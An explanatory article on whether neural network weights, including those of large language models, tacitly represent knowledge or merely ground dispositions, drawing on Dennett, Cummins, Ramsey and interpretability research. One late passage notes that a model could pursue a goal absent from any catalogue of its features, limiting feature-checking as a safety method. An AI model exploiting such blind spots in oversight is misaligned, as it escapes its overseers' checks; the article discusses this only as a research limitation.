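# Tacit Representation and Whether Network Weights Encode Knowledge or Only Dispositions

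## What are weights, representations and dispositions?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights. A network trained on enough English text will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", yet its weights contain no sentence about France. Since the 1980s, philosophers of mind have argued over how to describe this. Some hold that the weights tacitly represent what the network has learned. On this view, the information is present because training has fitted the network to act in accordance with it, though no distinct item carries it. Others hold that the weights only give the network dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. The argument began over small experimental networks. It now bears on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because researchers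 who study these models often speak of facts stored in their weights.

### Weights and activations

A network consists of units with connections between them. In the simplest kind, the feedforward network, input units receive the data, output units deliver the result, and hidden units lie in between. As the network processes an input, each unit takes on a numerical value, called its activation. Each connection has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one unit affects another. If the weight is negative, activity in the sending unit lowers the receiving unit's activation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the usual way to calculate a unit's activation, which is to multiply each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, add up the products, and adjust the total, for instance by setting it to zero if it falls below a threshold.

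This sum of products is a dot product. If a hidden unit has three incoming connections with weights 2, −1 and 1, input activations of 1, 0 and 1 give a dot product of (2 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 3. Activations of 0, 1 and 1 give 0, and activations of 0, 1 and 0 give −1, which a threshold at zero turns into 0. So the unit responds strongly to inputs whose highs and lows line up with its weights, and weakly or not at all to others. Wollowski's lecture slides, *Transformers* (2025), therefore present the dot product as a way to calculate how similar two vectors (lists of numbers) are. The measure is rough, because doubling every input activation doubles the dot product even though the pattern matches the weights no better than before.

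Training sets a network's weights, usually starting from random values. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a program trains a network to tell male from female faces. It feeds in a picture, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer. It may repeat this, picture after picture, for hundreds of thousands of rounds.

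The small example above shows what one such shift does. Suppose the unit should have produced 4 for the input 1, 0, 1. The program might raise the first weight to 2.1 and the third to 1.1, which lifts the total from 3 to 3.2. It leaves the second weight unchanged, since an input of 0 contributes nothing whatever its weight. But the unit's response to 0, 1, 1 also changes, from 0 to 0.1, although that input played no part in the correction. Many inputs use the same weight, so what a network learns from one example gets mixed in with what it has learned from others.

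The weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with each input. Our unit takes the value 3 for one input and 0 for the next, and no trace of the 3 remains. So anything a feedforward network contributes to an answer beyond the input itself must come from its weights and its fixed wiring. Connectionists, the researchers who model thought with such networks, say in this sense that information is stored in the weights. Whether the weights store information in anything like the way a filing cabinet does is a separate question.

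### From prompt to answer

A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. More precisely, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the text "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Most current large language models use a design called the transformer. The philosopher Budding (2025) gives a simplified outline of it in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* For the prompt "The capital of France is", the steps are roughly as follows.

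1. The model splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each of them, its embedding. Training has fixed these vectors along with the other weights.
2. The vectors pass through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block begins with an attention layer, which brings information from earlier tokens into the vector of a later one. In this way the vector at "is" can come to depend on the earlier "capital" and "France".
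3. Each block then has an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. It is a small feedforward network. One grid of weights takes dot products with the incoming vector, a nonlinear step such as a threshold adjusts the results, and another grid of weights turns them back into a vector of the original length.
4. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If training has gone well, "Paris" comes out high.
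5. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs through the whole process again.

Neither kind of layer throws away the vector it receives. As Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, write it, a block computes

x′ = x + A + M

where x is a token's vector on entering the block, A is what the attention layer adds, M is what the MLP layer adds, and x′ is the vector that goes on to the next block. The vector is a running total. Both kinds of layer have weights, and there are a great many of them: the model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, a count that takes in the weights and some further trained numbers called biases. Hong and colleagues regard the MLP layers as the main store of a model's factual knowledge, following an account that treats each layer as a memory of paired keys and values.

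Jurafsky and Martin explain that a model trained to continue text can answer questions because its training text contains many questions followed by answers, which makes an answer a probable continuation of a question. Given a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles" and then, with "Charles" added to the text, to "Darwin". One could say that the model has merely learned which words tend to follow which. Jurafsky and Martin say that models acquire knowledge of the world by learning to predict words. Both descriptions fit this outline of the mechanism, so the outline gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

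### Content, vehicle and error

A representation is something that stands for, or is about, something else. The entry on mental representation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a representation's content, what it represents, from its vehicle, the item that carries the content. Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) gives the example of the belief that Columbus is the capital of Ohio. The content concerns Ohio, its seat of government and Columbus, and the vehicle is presumably some state of the believer's brain. A printed sentence and a map with a star marking Columbus are quite different vehicles that could carry much the same content.

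A representation can also be wrong, and a theory of representation has to allow for this. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the point with a toy theory on which an inner state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a red wall causes state R, and so does a white wall under a hidden red lamp. On the toy theory, R means "a red wall, or a white wall in red light", so it is true in both cases. The theory therefore makes error impossible and removes any difference between representing the wall and merely reacting to it. Ramsey likewise holds that a state that could not misrepresent anything would not be playing a representational role.

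Ramsey also complains that cognitive scientists often use "representation" for any inner state that has effects. A theorist could likewise propose a representational theory of disease and mean only viruses and bacteria by "representations". The theory might explain illness very well, but only because viruses and bacteria are infectious agents. Calling them representations would add nothing to the explanation. Similarly, it is true and important that certain weights cause a language model to output "Paris", but that alone does not make them a representation of anything.

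It is easier to see how activations could be representations than how weights could. NETtalk, a 1987 network that converts English text into speech sounds, developed one characteristic pattern of activation across its hidden units for consonants and another for vowels. If the vowel pattern appeared in response to a consonant, it would be natural to call that a mistake. A language model's weights, by contrast, are the same whether the prompt concerns France or long division, and many of them affect the replies to both. It is therefore much less obvious which part of them would be the vehicle for a content about Paris. It is also unclear what would count as an error. If a model answers "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France, its weights might carry a false content, or the model might only have produced an output that we did not want.

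### Dispositions and what underlies them

The standard example of a disposition is the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks. On the simplest analysis, stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to give a certain response to a certain trigger if and only if it would give that response if the trigger occurred. One well-known counterexample is a glass wrapped in packing material, which would not break if someone struck it, though most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. Similarly, a language model told to answer every question wrongly may not answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, though it would still tend to under ordinary conditions. A failure to respond is therefore weak evidence that the disposition is absent.

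Dispositions also differ in breadth. A single-track disposition links one trigger to one response, such as a doorbell's disposition to ring when someone presses the button. A multi-track disposition links many triggers to many responses. Electric charge is an example, because a charged particle is disposed to undergo a different force at each distance from another charge. Vetter (2013) argues in *Multi-track dispositions* that any disposition whose trigger is a variable quantity must have infinitely many tracks. A few philosophers deny that a single disposition can have more than one track.

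Dispositions can be narrow or broad. A tendency to produce "Paris" after one exact string of words is about as narrow as a doorbell's tendency to ring when pressed. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France has a broader disposition, and will usually also correct a friend who says it is Lyon and get on the right train for a meeting in the capital. Saying that a network has "dispositions" leaves open whether it has one broad disposition of this kind or many narrow ones.

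A disposition normally has a categorical basis, the structure that gives the thing its disposition. The basis of a glass's fragility is something about its microstructure. Many writers say "causal basis" instead, which leaves open whether the underlying property might itself be dispositional. David Armstrong identified a disposition with its basis. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson replied that fragility is the further property of having some basis or other that leads to breaking, which would allow a glass and a china cup to share it despite their different structures.

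Both sides of the dispute can accept that a network's weights and wiring together are the basis of its dispositions. They disagree about whether that basis is also a vehicle of content. A disposition can have a basis that represents nothing, such as the microstructure that makes a glass break when struck.

### What the dispute is about

A model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Do its weights represent the fact that Paris is the capital, or do they only make it give that answer?

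Budding describes two clear cases on either side of this one. The first is explicit representation, where a distinct item carries the content and its presence explains the system's answer. For example, a conventional question-answering program might find the statement "Paris is the capital of France" in a database and use it to produce its answer. The second is mere conformity, where a system's behaviour fits a rule whatever goes on inside it. Conformity is easy to achieve. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform both to a rule about pointy and floppy ears and to one about slitted and round pupils, so long as every animal in the pictures fits both. A language model has no database of statements to consult when it answers from its weights alone. It could still be doing more than conforming to rules, and the argument is about whether it does.

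The two answers to the question about Paris need not exclude each other. On a common view, described in Mumford's *Dispositions* (1998), to have a belief is to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes dispositional beliefs from the judgments a person is actively making. For example, people still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep. He suggests that in a neural network the weights would encode the dispositional attitudes and the activations the active ones, but he makes the suggestion in passing and without argument, so it cannot settle much. It does show that a critic of tacit representation needs a reason to think that the weights do nothing more than ground dispositions, because evidence that they ground dispositions is compatible with the defender's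 view. The defender has to find something in the weights that the microstructure of a glass lacks.

Whether a model's weights encode knowledge or only dispositions affects how we explain what the model does. If its answers about France's capital, its government and the way to the Élysée Palace all depend on one stored content, then a single fact about the model explains them all, and we have reason to expect the right answer to a related question nobody has tried. If the model has only separate tendencies, each needs its own explanation, and success on one question gives us little reason to expect success on another.

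Whether weights encode knowledge or only dispositions also affects what engineers are doing when they edit a model's facts. Locating a fact would mean finding its vehicle, the physical structure that carries it, if it has one. If it has none, a search may still find weights that matter more than others to a given answer. Hong and colleagues cite work on editing or removing specific knowledge by manipulating particular groups of MLP weights. Suppose such an edit makes a model name Lyon as the capital of France. If the edit has changed a stored content, the model should also place the French president's residence in Lyon or show some sign of conflict. If it has changed only a narrow disposition, the other answers may stay the same. Removal is harder to interpret, because when a model stops producing an unwanted fact, the edit may have destroyed whatever underlay the answer or only blocked it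 from producing the answer.

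## What does it mean for a system to hold information it never writes down?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "tacit representation" for a case between a statement in a database and mere conformity to a rule. He wrote his essay *Styles of Mental Representation* (1982–83) when the standard theory in cognitive science was that thinking consists of operations on explicit symbols. Dennett thought this theory neglected much of what goes on even inside a computer. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) sets out the three styles of representation that Dennett's essay distinguishes.

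In the explicit style, a system stores information as an item it can interpret and use, such as a statement in a database. Implicit representation covers whatever follows logically from the explicit items. A system that explicitly represents "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it never draws the conclusion. Implicit representation does little to explain a neural network's weights, because it requires something to be explicit already. Dennett introduced the tacit style mainly through an example.

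### The pocket calculator

Does a pocket calculator represent the truths of arithmetic explicitly, implicitly or tacitly? The numbers someone types in, various interim results and the answer on the display are explicit. But the calculator does not get from 2 + 2 to 4 by looking up a stored statement that 2 + 2 = 4.

A simplified adding circuit shows how a calculator can add without storing sums or rules. The circuit works in binary, where 2 is 10 and 4 is 100, and adds the columns from right to left. In each column it outputs a 1 if an odd number of the incoming digits are 1, and it carries a 1 to the next column if at least two are. For 10 + 10, the right-hand column gives 0 with nothing to carry. The middle column gives 0 and carries 1, which becomes the first digit of 100. No part of the circuit has the content that 2 + 2 = 4, and no part states the rule for carrying. Engineers who knew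 the rules of arithmetic arranged the components so that the device would conform to them. Dennett credits the calculator with a "dispositional competence", and Spitzer says its circuitry tacitly represents how to do arithmetic.

Another calculator could give the same answers from a table. The parable *Artificial Addition* is set in an imaginary world where all calculators work this way, and experts enter the sums by hand for numbers from zero to one hundred. That takes 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. Spitzer counts the entries in such a table as explicit representations because the device adds 2 and 2 by finding the entry for that pair and displaying the answer stored there.

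The two calculators give the same answers within the range of the table, but they fail differently. If someone changes the table's entry for 2 + 2 to 5, every other sum stays right. If the carry out of the middle column fails in the adding circuit, 2 + 2 comes out as 0, 3 + 2 as 1 and 6 + 2 as 4, because all three sums depend on that carry. So interfering with a device can reveal whether it stores each answer separately, which its correct answers alone would not show.

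Even the table calculator is not fully explicit, because it needs circuitry to find the right entry and no entry describes that circuitry. A second table with instructions for using the first would itself require some means of using it. As Steiner (2005) notes in *Mental Explicitness*, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, the best-known defenders of the classical theory, accepted this. Fodor applied his slogan, "No intentional causation without explicit representation", only to the contents of thoughts that are actively causing something. The rules by which a system processes those thoughts must at some point be hardwired, or it would need a further rule for following each rule. Dennett and the classical theorists therefore agree that no system runs on explicit representations alone, but Dennett proposed counting the hardwired part as a kind of representation too.

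### The chess program and its queen

Dennett also described how the designer of one chess program complained about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, since an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet Dennett said that nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early".

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks what could make such a remark true. He wants to know whether the information is in the system in some sense that helps to explain its play, although no symbol there has that content. He calls this inexplicit information, and he allows it to be false. This is a stronger claim than that the program behaves as if it had the goal. It also differs from a case in which the program has a rule to form the goal of deploying whichever piece it currently rates highest, which early in the game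 might usually be the queen. The program's text would not mention early queen moves, but the running system would construct an explicit goal to deploy the queen. Cummins assumes that nothing like this happens.

One kind of unwritten information is control-implicit information, which depends on the point a program has reached. Cummins imagines a system that diagnoses faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after verifying that the power supply works. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working. It doesn't need to record this in memory, because it could not have reached that instruction otherwise.

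The chess program's habit could arise in a similar way. Suppose that it considers its pieces in order, from the lowest rated to the highest, and turns to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move with a lesser piece. Suppose also that it gives aggressive moves higher scores, which suits the middle of the game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so moves with the lesser pieces score badly and the program turns to the queen far too soon. It acts as if no other move will do, although it never represents an early queen move as a goal.

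Control-implicit information is a poor model for what a network's fixed weights hold, because it comes and goes as a program runs. The fault checker, for example, does not have the information about the power supply until it has run the test.

Domain-implicit information depends on the surroundings as well as the program. Cummins's example is a set of directions from your house to his, with only left and right turns and numbers of intersections and houses. The directions never state where he lives. If he also gave you directions to Paul's house, you could not tell from the two sets alone whether he and Paul live in the same place. You would have to follow them, on the ground or on a detailed map. Still, if the directions to his house led you to the bus depot, you could fairly complain that he had given you the wrong information.

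The program might bring its queen out early for the same sort of reason. Its tactics for controlling the centre of the board might be weak, and good opponents might exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins thinks it would then be misleading to say that the program thinks it should move its queen early. If anyone has that goal, it is the opponent. The flaw is still in the program, just as the location of Cummins's house is in the directions.

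In this example, the same left and right turns would lead somewhere else if you started from a different house. Likewise, if some of the knowledge we credit to a network is domain-implicit, we cannot find it by inspecting the weights unless we also know what inputs the network receives and what happens to its outputs.

### Representing a rule and executing it

The last kind of inexplicit information comes from the rules a system executes, and it is the closest to what a network's weights might hold. Cummins introduces it with a system that diagnoses faults in household appliances. An expert repairer seems to follow a rule to check whether an appliance is plugged in if it doesn't start. A novice is more likely to begin with the belief that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and to infer that the plug needs checking. The novice will be slower and will make different mistakes.

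A system can have the expert's rule in two ways. Its memory may contain a representation of the rule, in which case Cummins accepts that the system knows the rule. Or the rule may be an instruction in the program that the system executes, in which case he argues that the system does not know it.

He applies this to a chess program that contains the instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. The programmer certainly believed that this was a good idea, and the system will behave as if it believed so too. But it represents the instruction only in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents the rule "if pulled, then stretch". The system simply brings out its queen, just as the rubber band stretches, and executing the rule amounts to having a disposition to behave that way.

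Cummins argues that a chess program's file on disk doesn't show that the chess system represents its program, because the file is a representation to a different system, the interpreter that reads and carries out the instructions. If someone built the same chess system directly into hardware, it would play just as before without any file. A language model's weights also sit in a file, which the software that runs the model reads. By Cummins's reasoning, the weights are representations to that software, and they represent only a long list of numbers to it, with nothing about France.

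The chess system represents the position of the pieces. It executes an instruction to update its record of the position after each move, and the record has two features that Cummins calls necessary for knowledge or belief. The system can use the record as a premise in reasoning and, if it can learn, can assess the record against evidence. The instruction about the queen has neither feature. Since these are necessary conditions, a state could meet both and still not be knowledge or belief.

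Experiments can investigate whether a language model can draw on a stored fact in many different inferences. Whether its weights are open to evidence is harder to judge. Weights change in response to text during training, but a separate program makes the changes. After training, a prompt may lead the model to give a different answer without changing the weights. A defender of the view that weights encode knowledge could say that the weights were open to evidence during training. Cummins's remark about learners does not settle whether that is enough.

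Cummins still thinks that inexplicit information plays an essential explanatory role and that cognitive science has neglected it. A system's knowledge can affect its behaviour only because the system executes instructions, and without them it would have no representations. Explaining behaviour by a rule the system executes is different in kind from explaining it by something the system knows. Cummins even denies that inexplicit information functions like *tacit* knowledge or belief.

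Cummins and Dennett can therefore agree on how the calculator works. They can also agree that it stores no rules of arithmetic and that an explanation of its answers must mention its circuitry. They differ partly over the word "representation", but their descriptions would also lead us to expect different things. A system that knows a rule in Cummins's sense can reason from the rule and revise it, whereas we should expect a system that only executes the rule to produce the behaviour and nothing more.

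The rubber band raises a difficulty for Cummins himself. He says that executing a rule puts information into the chess system, but the rubber band also executes a rule, so it is unclear why it wouldn't have information about stretching. Cummins observes that we can ordinarily say a chess program knows how to play but not that a rubber band knows how to stretch, which describes the difference without explaining it. A better answer might be that the chess system's rule operates on representations, such as its record of the position, while the rubber band has none. That would explain why we attribute information to one and not the other, but it would not make the rule itself a representation. Ramsey later built his case against tacit representation on a similar worry.

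### Does the circuitry carry information about arithmetic?

An early complaint about Dennett's account was that it is ambiguous. He may have meant only that the calculator conforms to arithmetic because engineers built it to, in which case it contains no more representations of arithmetic than a paper aeroplane contains of aerodynamics. Or he may have meant that something inside the device carries the content, as a separate rule in a program might, even if no database lists it. The calculator fits the first, weaker reading better. A defender of tacit representation in neural networks needs the second, stronger one, since nobody disputes that training makes a network conform to its data.

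Spitzer agrees that Dennett said less about the tacit style than about the other two, and defines a tacit representation as the structure that gives a system some disposition. This is very close to the definition of a categorical basis, so without a further condition it would count the microstructure of a fragile glass as a tacit representation.

Spitzer takes the further conditions from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who holds that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Roughly, a state carries information about whatever reliably causes it. Smoke carries information about fire because fire reliably causes smoke, but it does not represent fire because it does not have the function of carrying that information.

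Spitzer argues that tacit representations meet both conditions. The argument about information relies on the everyday sense of the word. A swimmer who learns to do a flip turn gains information about how to do one, and the bodily structures behind the skill carry that information. The argument about function relies on the structure's history. Engineers gave the calculator's circuitry its function. Natural selection did the same for the body of a female cricket, which steers her towards a singing male without any apparent need for an internal map.

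The step about function is the weak one. Engineers designed the circuitry to add, but it does not follow that they designed it to carry information about adding. A heart's function is to pump blood, but we do not conclude that its function is also to carry information about how to pump. The possibility of error does not help the argument either. A calculator with a broken carry circuit gives wrong answers, and a heart with a damaged valve pumps badly, but we can describe both as malfunctions without supposing that either contains a false representation.

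The information condition is also a problem. In Dretske's stricter sense, a state carries information by varying with the thing it is about. The sum of 2 and 2 must be 4, so there is no variation for the circuitry to track. The everyday sense avoids this problem but is too broad. In a passage that Spitzer quotes, Dretske explains it in terms of what one could learn from a signal. Someone could learn how to add by studying the circuit, but they could also learn a good deal about a lock by studying its key. As it stands, Spitzer's defence shows that engineers designed the circuitry for a purpose and that it serves that purpose, but not that it represents arithmetic.

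Unlike the calculator's circuitry, a trained network's weights vary with the fact in roughly the way Dretske requires. If France had a different capital, the training text would have been different, and so would the weights. On his account, learning can also give a state a function, and Spitzer includes connectionist networks among the systems that could have tacit representations. But training adjusts a language model to predict text. Whether this gives its weights the function of carrying information about France is as unclear as whether engineers gave the calculator's circuitry the function of carrying information about arithmetic. Spitzer also reserves tacit representation for knowing how to do things and assigns knowledge of facts to the explicit and implicit styles, so the defence would need further argument to cover the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

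### Must everything a network knows appear as a feature?

Dennett's point about explicit representation has resurfaced in interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Researchers have found that certain patterns in a model's activations correlate with recognisable subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or text in Arabic. Each pattern is a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in a vector. To find these directions, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation vector down into a few directions from a very large catalogue. Anthropic's researchers built a catalogue of 34 million directions and speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more to find.

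In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024), who worked on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, questioned what a catalogue of a model's features could achieve. The post distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions, for which Smith thinks the evidence is good, from the strong claim that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. If the strong claim is true and each direction has a single meaning that people can understand, a large enough catalogue would describe everything the model does. Some researchers had proposed to make models safe on roughly this basis, by listing all the features and checking each one.

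One reason to think that many features remain undiscovered, according to Smith, is that models can state facts for which nobody has found a feature. This is a good reason only if a network needs a direction for everything it knows, and Smith turns to Dennett on this point. A chess player may well represent the board explicitly, but must still choose a move on that inner board, which is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board, so at some point the explicit representations have to stop. A network might have no feature for the rule about how knights move, only a collection of circuits and heuristics that together produce legal knight moves.

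Smith's other chess example is AlphaZero, a program that combines neural networks with a search through possible continuations. It may choose one move over another because a search 200 moves deep gave the first a better expected result. The program must register which move it has chosen, but it might not represent the reasons for the choice anywhere.

In the replies to the post, one commenter doubted that current techniques could distinguish a network that violates the strong hypothesis from one whose features people cannot understand. Smith answered that a mechanism that clearly does a job but does not break down into directions would count against the hypothesis. A reader asked whether a transformer's MLP layers were obvious examples, and Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation. But *Toy Models of Superposition* had encouraged the idea that one could explain even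 MLP layers as operations on directions, with everything left over acting as noise.

Another reader suggested testing for tacit representation with a formal measure of how hard a task is to learn. Smith thought this was the wrong sort of measure because the task of ranking chess moves is the same whether a program uses an explicit rule, a search or a neural network. The same point applies to the two calculators. Whether a representation is explicit or tacit depends on how a system does the task, so we can't determine it from the difficulty of the task or the correctness of the answers.

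In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". Smith gives most weight to the regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still need to explain how the feature comes to stand for the concept. This is a strong objection to treating a catalogue of features as a full explanation, but it does much less to show which contents a network holds tacitly. Some processing must happen without explicit representations, but the fact that Paris is the capital of France might still have its own feature.

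The features in this debate are also patterns of activation. A feature for Paris, if a model has one, is active only while the model is processing a suitable input, and the rest of the time there are only the weights. So even if the strong hypothesis is true, we still have to ask whether the weights represent the fact or only dispose the model to produce the feature.

A bacterium behaves in ways that tend to maximise its descendants, although nothing inside it represents that goal explicitly. Smith allows us to say, in Dennett's vocabulary, that it pursues the goal tacitly, or to say that it does not represent the goal at all. Either way, it pursues the goal effectively, and a model could likewise pursue a goal that appears nowhere in a catalogue of its features. This is a serious problem for the plan to make models safe by checking every feature, and it would be just as serious if Cummins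 were right that executing a rule is not a way of representing it.

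## Why does Ramsey say that weights hold only dispositions?

Cummins held that a system does not represent the rules it executes, though he thought the rules still put information into it. The philosopher William Ramsey went further about neural networks, arguing in *Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?* (1997) that connectionist accounts of thinking would lose nothing if we stopped viewing weights and hidden units as representations. Ten years later, in *Representation Reconsidered*, he made the stronger claim that they are not representations.

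Ramsey thinks the word "representation" is no longer useful here, and he compares it to the celestial spheres. In Ptolemy's astronomy, a solid sphere kept the stars in formation as they circled the Earth. Copernicus explained the stars' motion by the Earth's spin, so nothing needed to hold them in place, but he kept the spheres anyway. Similarly, Ramsey says, theories that explained thinking as operations on symbols needed representations, and connectionists carried them over into theories that don't need them.

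### The job-description challenge

In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of the 2007 book, Ramsey says that a theory that calls an inner state a representation must explain, in physical or computational terms, how the state functions as one. In particular, the state's content must be relevant to what the state does. Ramsey calls this the job-description challenge. A biologist who posits genes meets a similar demand by saying what genes do, and other researchers can then look for the molecules that do it.

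Suppose a biologist claims that an organ contains a pump, but can explain how it pumps only by saying that it absorbs a chemical. A pump has to move material from one place to another, so the biologist has described something more like a sponge. Calling it a pump misleads people into expecting it to do what pumps do.

The challenge is separate from the question of how a state gets its content. A compass needle's position depends on the Earth's magnetic field, and this dependence may explain why the needle is about north. But someone could understand the magnetism without knowing that travellers use the needle to find their way, which is what makes it function as a representation. A language model's weights likewise depend on which city is the capital of France. Even if that dependence gives the weights content, we would still need to explain how they function as a representation.

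A compass needle serves as a representation because a traveller reads it. A theory of the mind can't put a similar reader inside the head, because it would then have to explain how that reader understands what it reads. But if the theory says only that one state causes another, it has described a causal relay rather than a representation. Ramsey thinks a satisfactory account has to avoid both problems, and that some classical theories do.

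Ramsey decides whether a state is a representation by describing what it does and asking whether we would naturally recognise that role as representing. He doesn't use a definition because he thinks that such definitions let in too much. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed that X designates Y for some process if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey points out that his digestion takes in a cold beer and that what it does next depends on what he has already eaten, so the beer would designate his lunch. He admits that his own method involves a judgment call, so his verdict on weights can be no more certain than that judgment.

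Ramsey objects to technical definitions of representation that settle in advance whether a system uses representations, which he thinks should be an empirical question with a possible answer of no. The psychologist Herbert Roitblat, for example, defined a representation as any internal change that experience causes. Under that definition, every weight that training has altered would be a representation, without further investigation. Ramsey pressed the point again in *Must cognition be representational?* (2017), arguing that building representation into the definition of cognition encourages notions of representation that explain nothing.

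### The argument about weights

The book's fifth chapter, *Tacit representation and its problems*, is about the idea that a system's dispositions are closely linked to knowledge it represents "inexplicitly". Together with the 1997 paper, it suggests the following argument.

1. Theorists say that a trained network's weights represent what it has learned because the weights dispose it to respond correctly.
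2. A structure is a representation only if it does the work of representing, so its content must be relevant to what it does.
3. Every physical structure grounds dispositions. A rock's shape and mass dispose it to roll downhill, but they do not represent how to roll. Grounding a disposition is therefore not the work of representing.
4. In a classical machine, a distinct stored rule can govern a distinct step. No weight in a network does this, so nobody can pick out the weight that carries a given rule and show what the rule's content contributes.
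5. So the weights only ground dispositions, and calling them representations adds nothing to the explanation.

*Metaphor and Truth*, Tonneau's (2011) review of the book, lists other examples besides the rock: if grounding a disposition were enough, photocopiers would know how to collate paper, and a vase would represent the fact that it breaks when hit hard. Ramsey concludes that a notion of representation this general is scientifically empty.

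In 1997 Ramsey asked only whether it helps to call weights representations and left open whether they are representations. He later called this a mistake. A structure can explain a great deal, as a network's weights certainly do, without explaining any of it by serving as a representation. Ramsey now says that such a structure isn't a representation.

### What the premises can support

The rock, like the fragile glass, shows that grounding a disposition is not enough to make something a representation. But a structure that grounds a disposition may still be a representation. A database entry for the capital of France disposes a question-answering program to print "Paris", and the entry is a representation if anything in a computer is. So the fact that dispositions are everywhere can show that grounding them is a bad reason to call weights representations, but it can't show that weights hold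 *only* dispositions.

To conclude that weights hold only dispositions, Ramsey needs there to be no better reason for saying that they encode knowledge. In his 1997 paper, he says that the standard reasons are inadequate, which leaves room for new ones. Gareth Evans and Martin Davies, for example, asked for a single inner state behind a whole family of responses, and Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie looked for a resemblance between the weights and what the network has learned about. Neither proposal relies merely on the fact that the weights dispose the network to answer correctly, so the example of the rock doesn't refute either one. Each would still have to meet the job-description challenge.

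The premise about distinct rules could fill part of the gap. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) had drawn a similar contrast earlier, in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They argued that if certain connectionist models of memory are right, there are no beliefs as common sense conceives of them, because such a network has no separate item for each thing it has learned. If we can't say which part of the network carries a content, it is hard to show that the content matters to what that part does.

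But being distinct and doing a distinct job do not make something a representation. The firing pin of a gun, one of Ramsey's own examples, has both features and represents nothing. The claim that representation requires a distinct item for each content also needs its own argument, because many contents might share one vehicle. The premise about distinct rules is therefore best taken as a separate objection, and neither it nor the point about rocks depends on the other.

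A disposition can also be confused with its categorical basis. Weights belong to the basis, which may have features that the disposition lacks. For example, a recipe on a kitchen wall may dispose a cook to salt the water, and the recipe is made of sentences although the cook's disposition is not. So even if a network's dispositions represent nothing, it does not follow that its weights represent nothing.

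Some of Ramsey's wording is open to this criticism. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez (2009), in *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?*, quote him as saying that tacit representations are nothing but "non representational dispositional states". But in another passage they quote, he asks how the dispositional nature of a system's internal structures could give them a representational function. This is a fair question about the basis and involves no fallacy, but it leaves open whether some other feature of the weights could give them that function.

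### Do the representations that Ramsey accepts survive?

Ramsey accepts two kinds of inner representation, both of which he associates with classical theories. The first kind consists of the inputs and outputs of subtasks. If a machine multiplies by repeated addition, the numerals that pass between the additions stand for numbers, just as the numerals in the original problem do. The second kind consists of the parts of an inner model. Suppose a family tree uses names and arrows to show that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Mary's father. A person can work out from the diagram that Ann is Mary's grandmother, and so could a machine that followed the arrows without understanding them. The names stand in for people because the relations in the diagram match those in the family.

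These representations ground dispositions too, but that isn't why Ramsey accepts them, so the rock example doesn't rule them out. His case for the inner model relies on two imaginary, mindless cars. One has rods sticking out of its front bumper, and when a wall pushes a rod in, a mechanism turns the car away from the wall. The other has a rudder that runs in a groove shaped like the track, so a bend in the groove turns the wheels at the right moment. Both cars get round the bend, but Ramsey thinks the rods are mere relays, whereas a stretch of the groove stands in for a stretch of the track.

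We could explain the second car without mentioning representation. The groove pushes the rudder and the rudder turns the wheels. Ramsey agrees, and he says elsewhere that we don't need to show that we *must* describe a system in representational terms. He thinks only that it is more natural to see the groove as a stand-in. So when he says that calling weights representations adds nothing, he must mean that, once we see what the weights do, we find nothing in it that we would recognise as standing in for something. If he meant only that a full account of the weights and activations would explain every output without calling the weights representations, his objection would count against the groove as well.

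Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez argue that the groove fails as a representation anyway, as does every other inner model. They imagine cutting a map into squares and reassembling it in the wrong order. The map no longer matches the terrain in any simple way, but a secret agent who knows the code can still navigate by it. They conclude that someone's ability to use the map explains the success, and that a match between map and terrain makes no sense without such users. If they are right, Ramsey has not described a representation that functions without a mind to read it.

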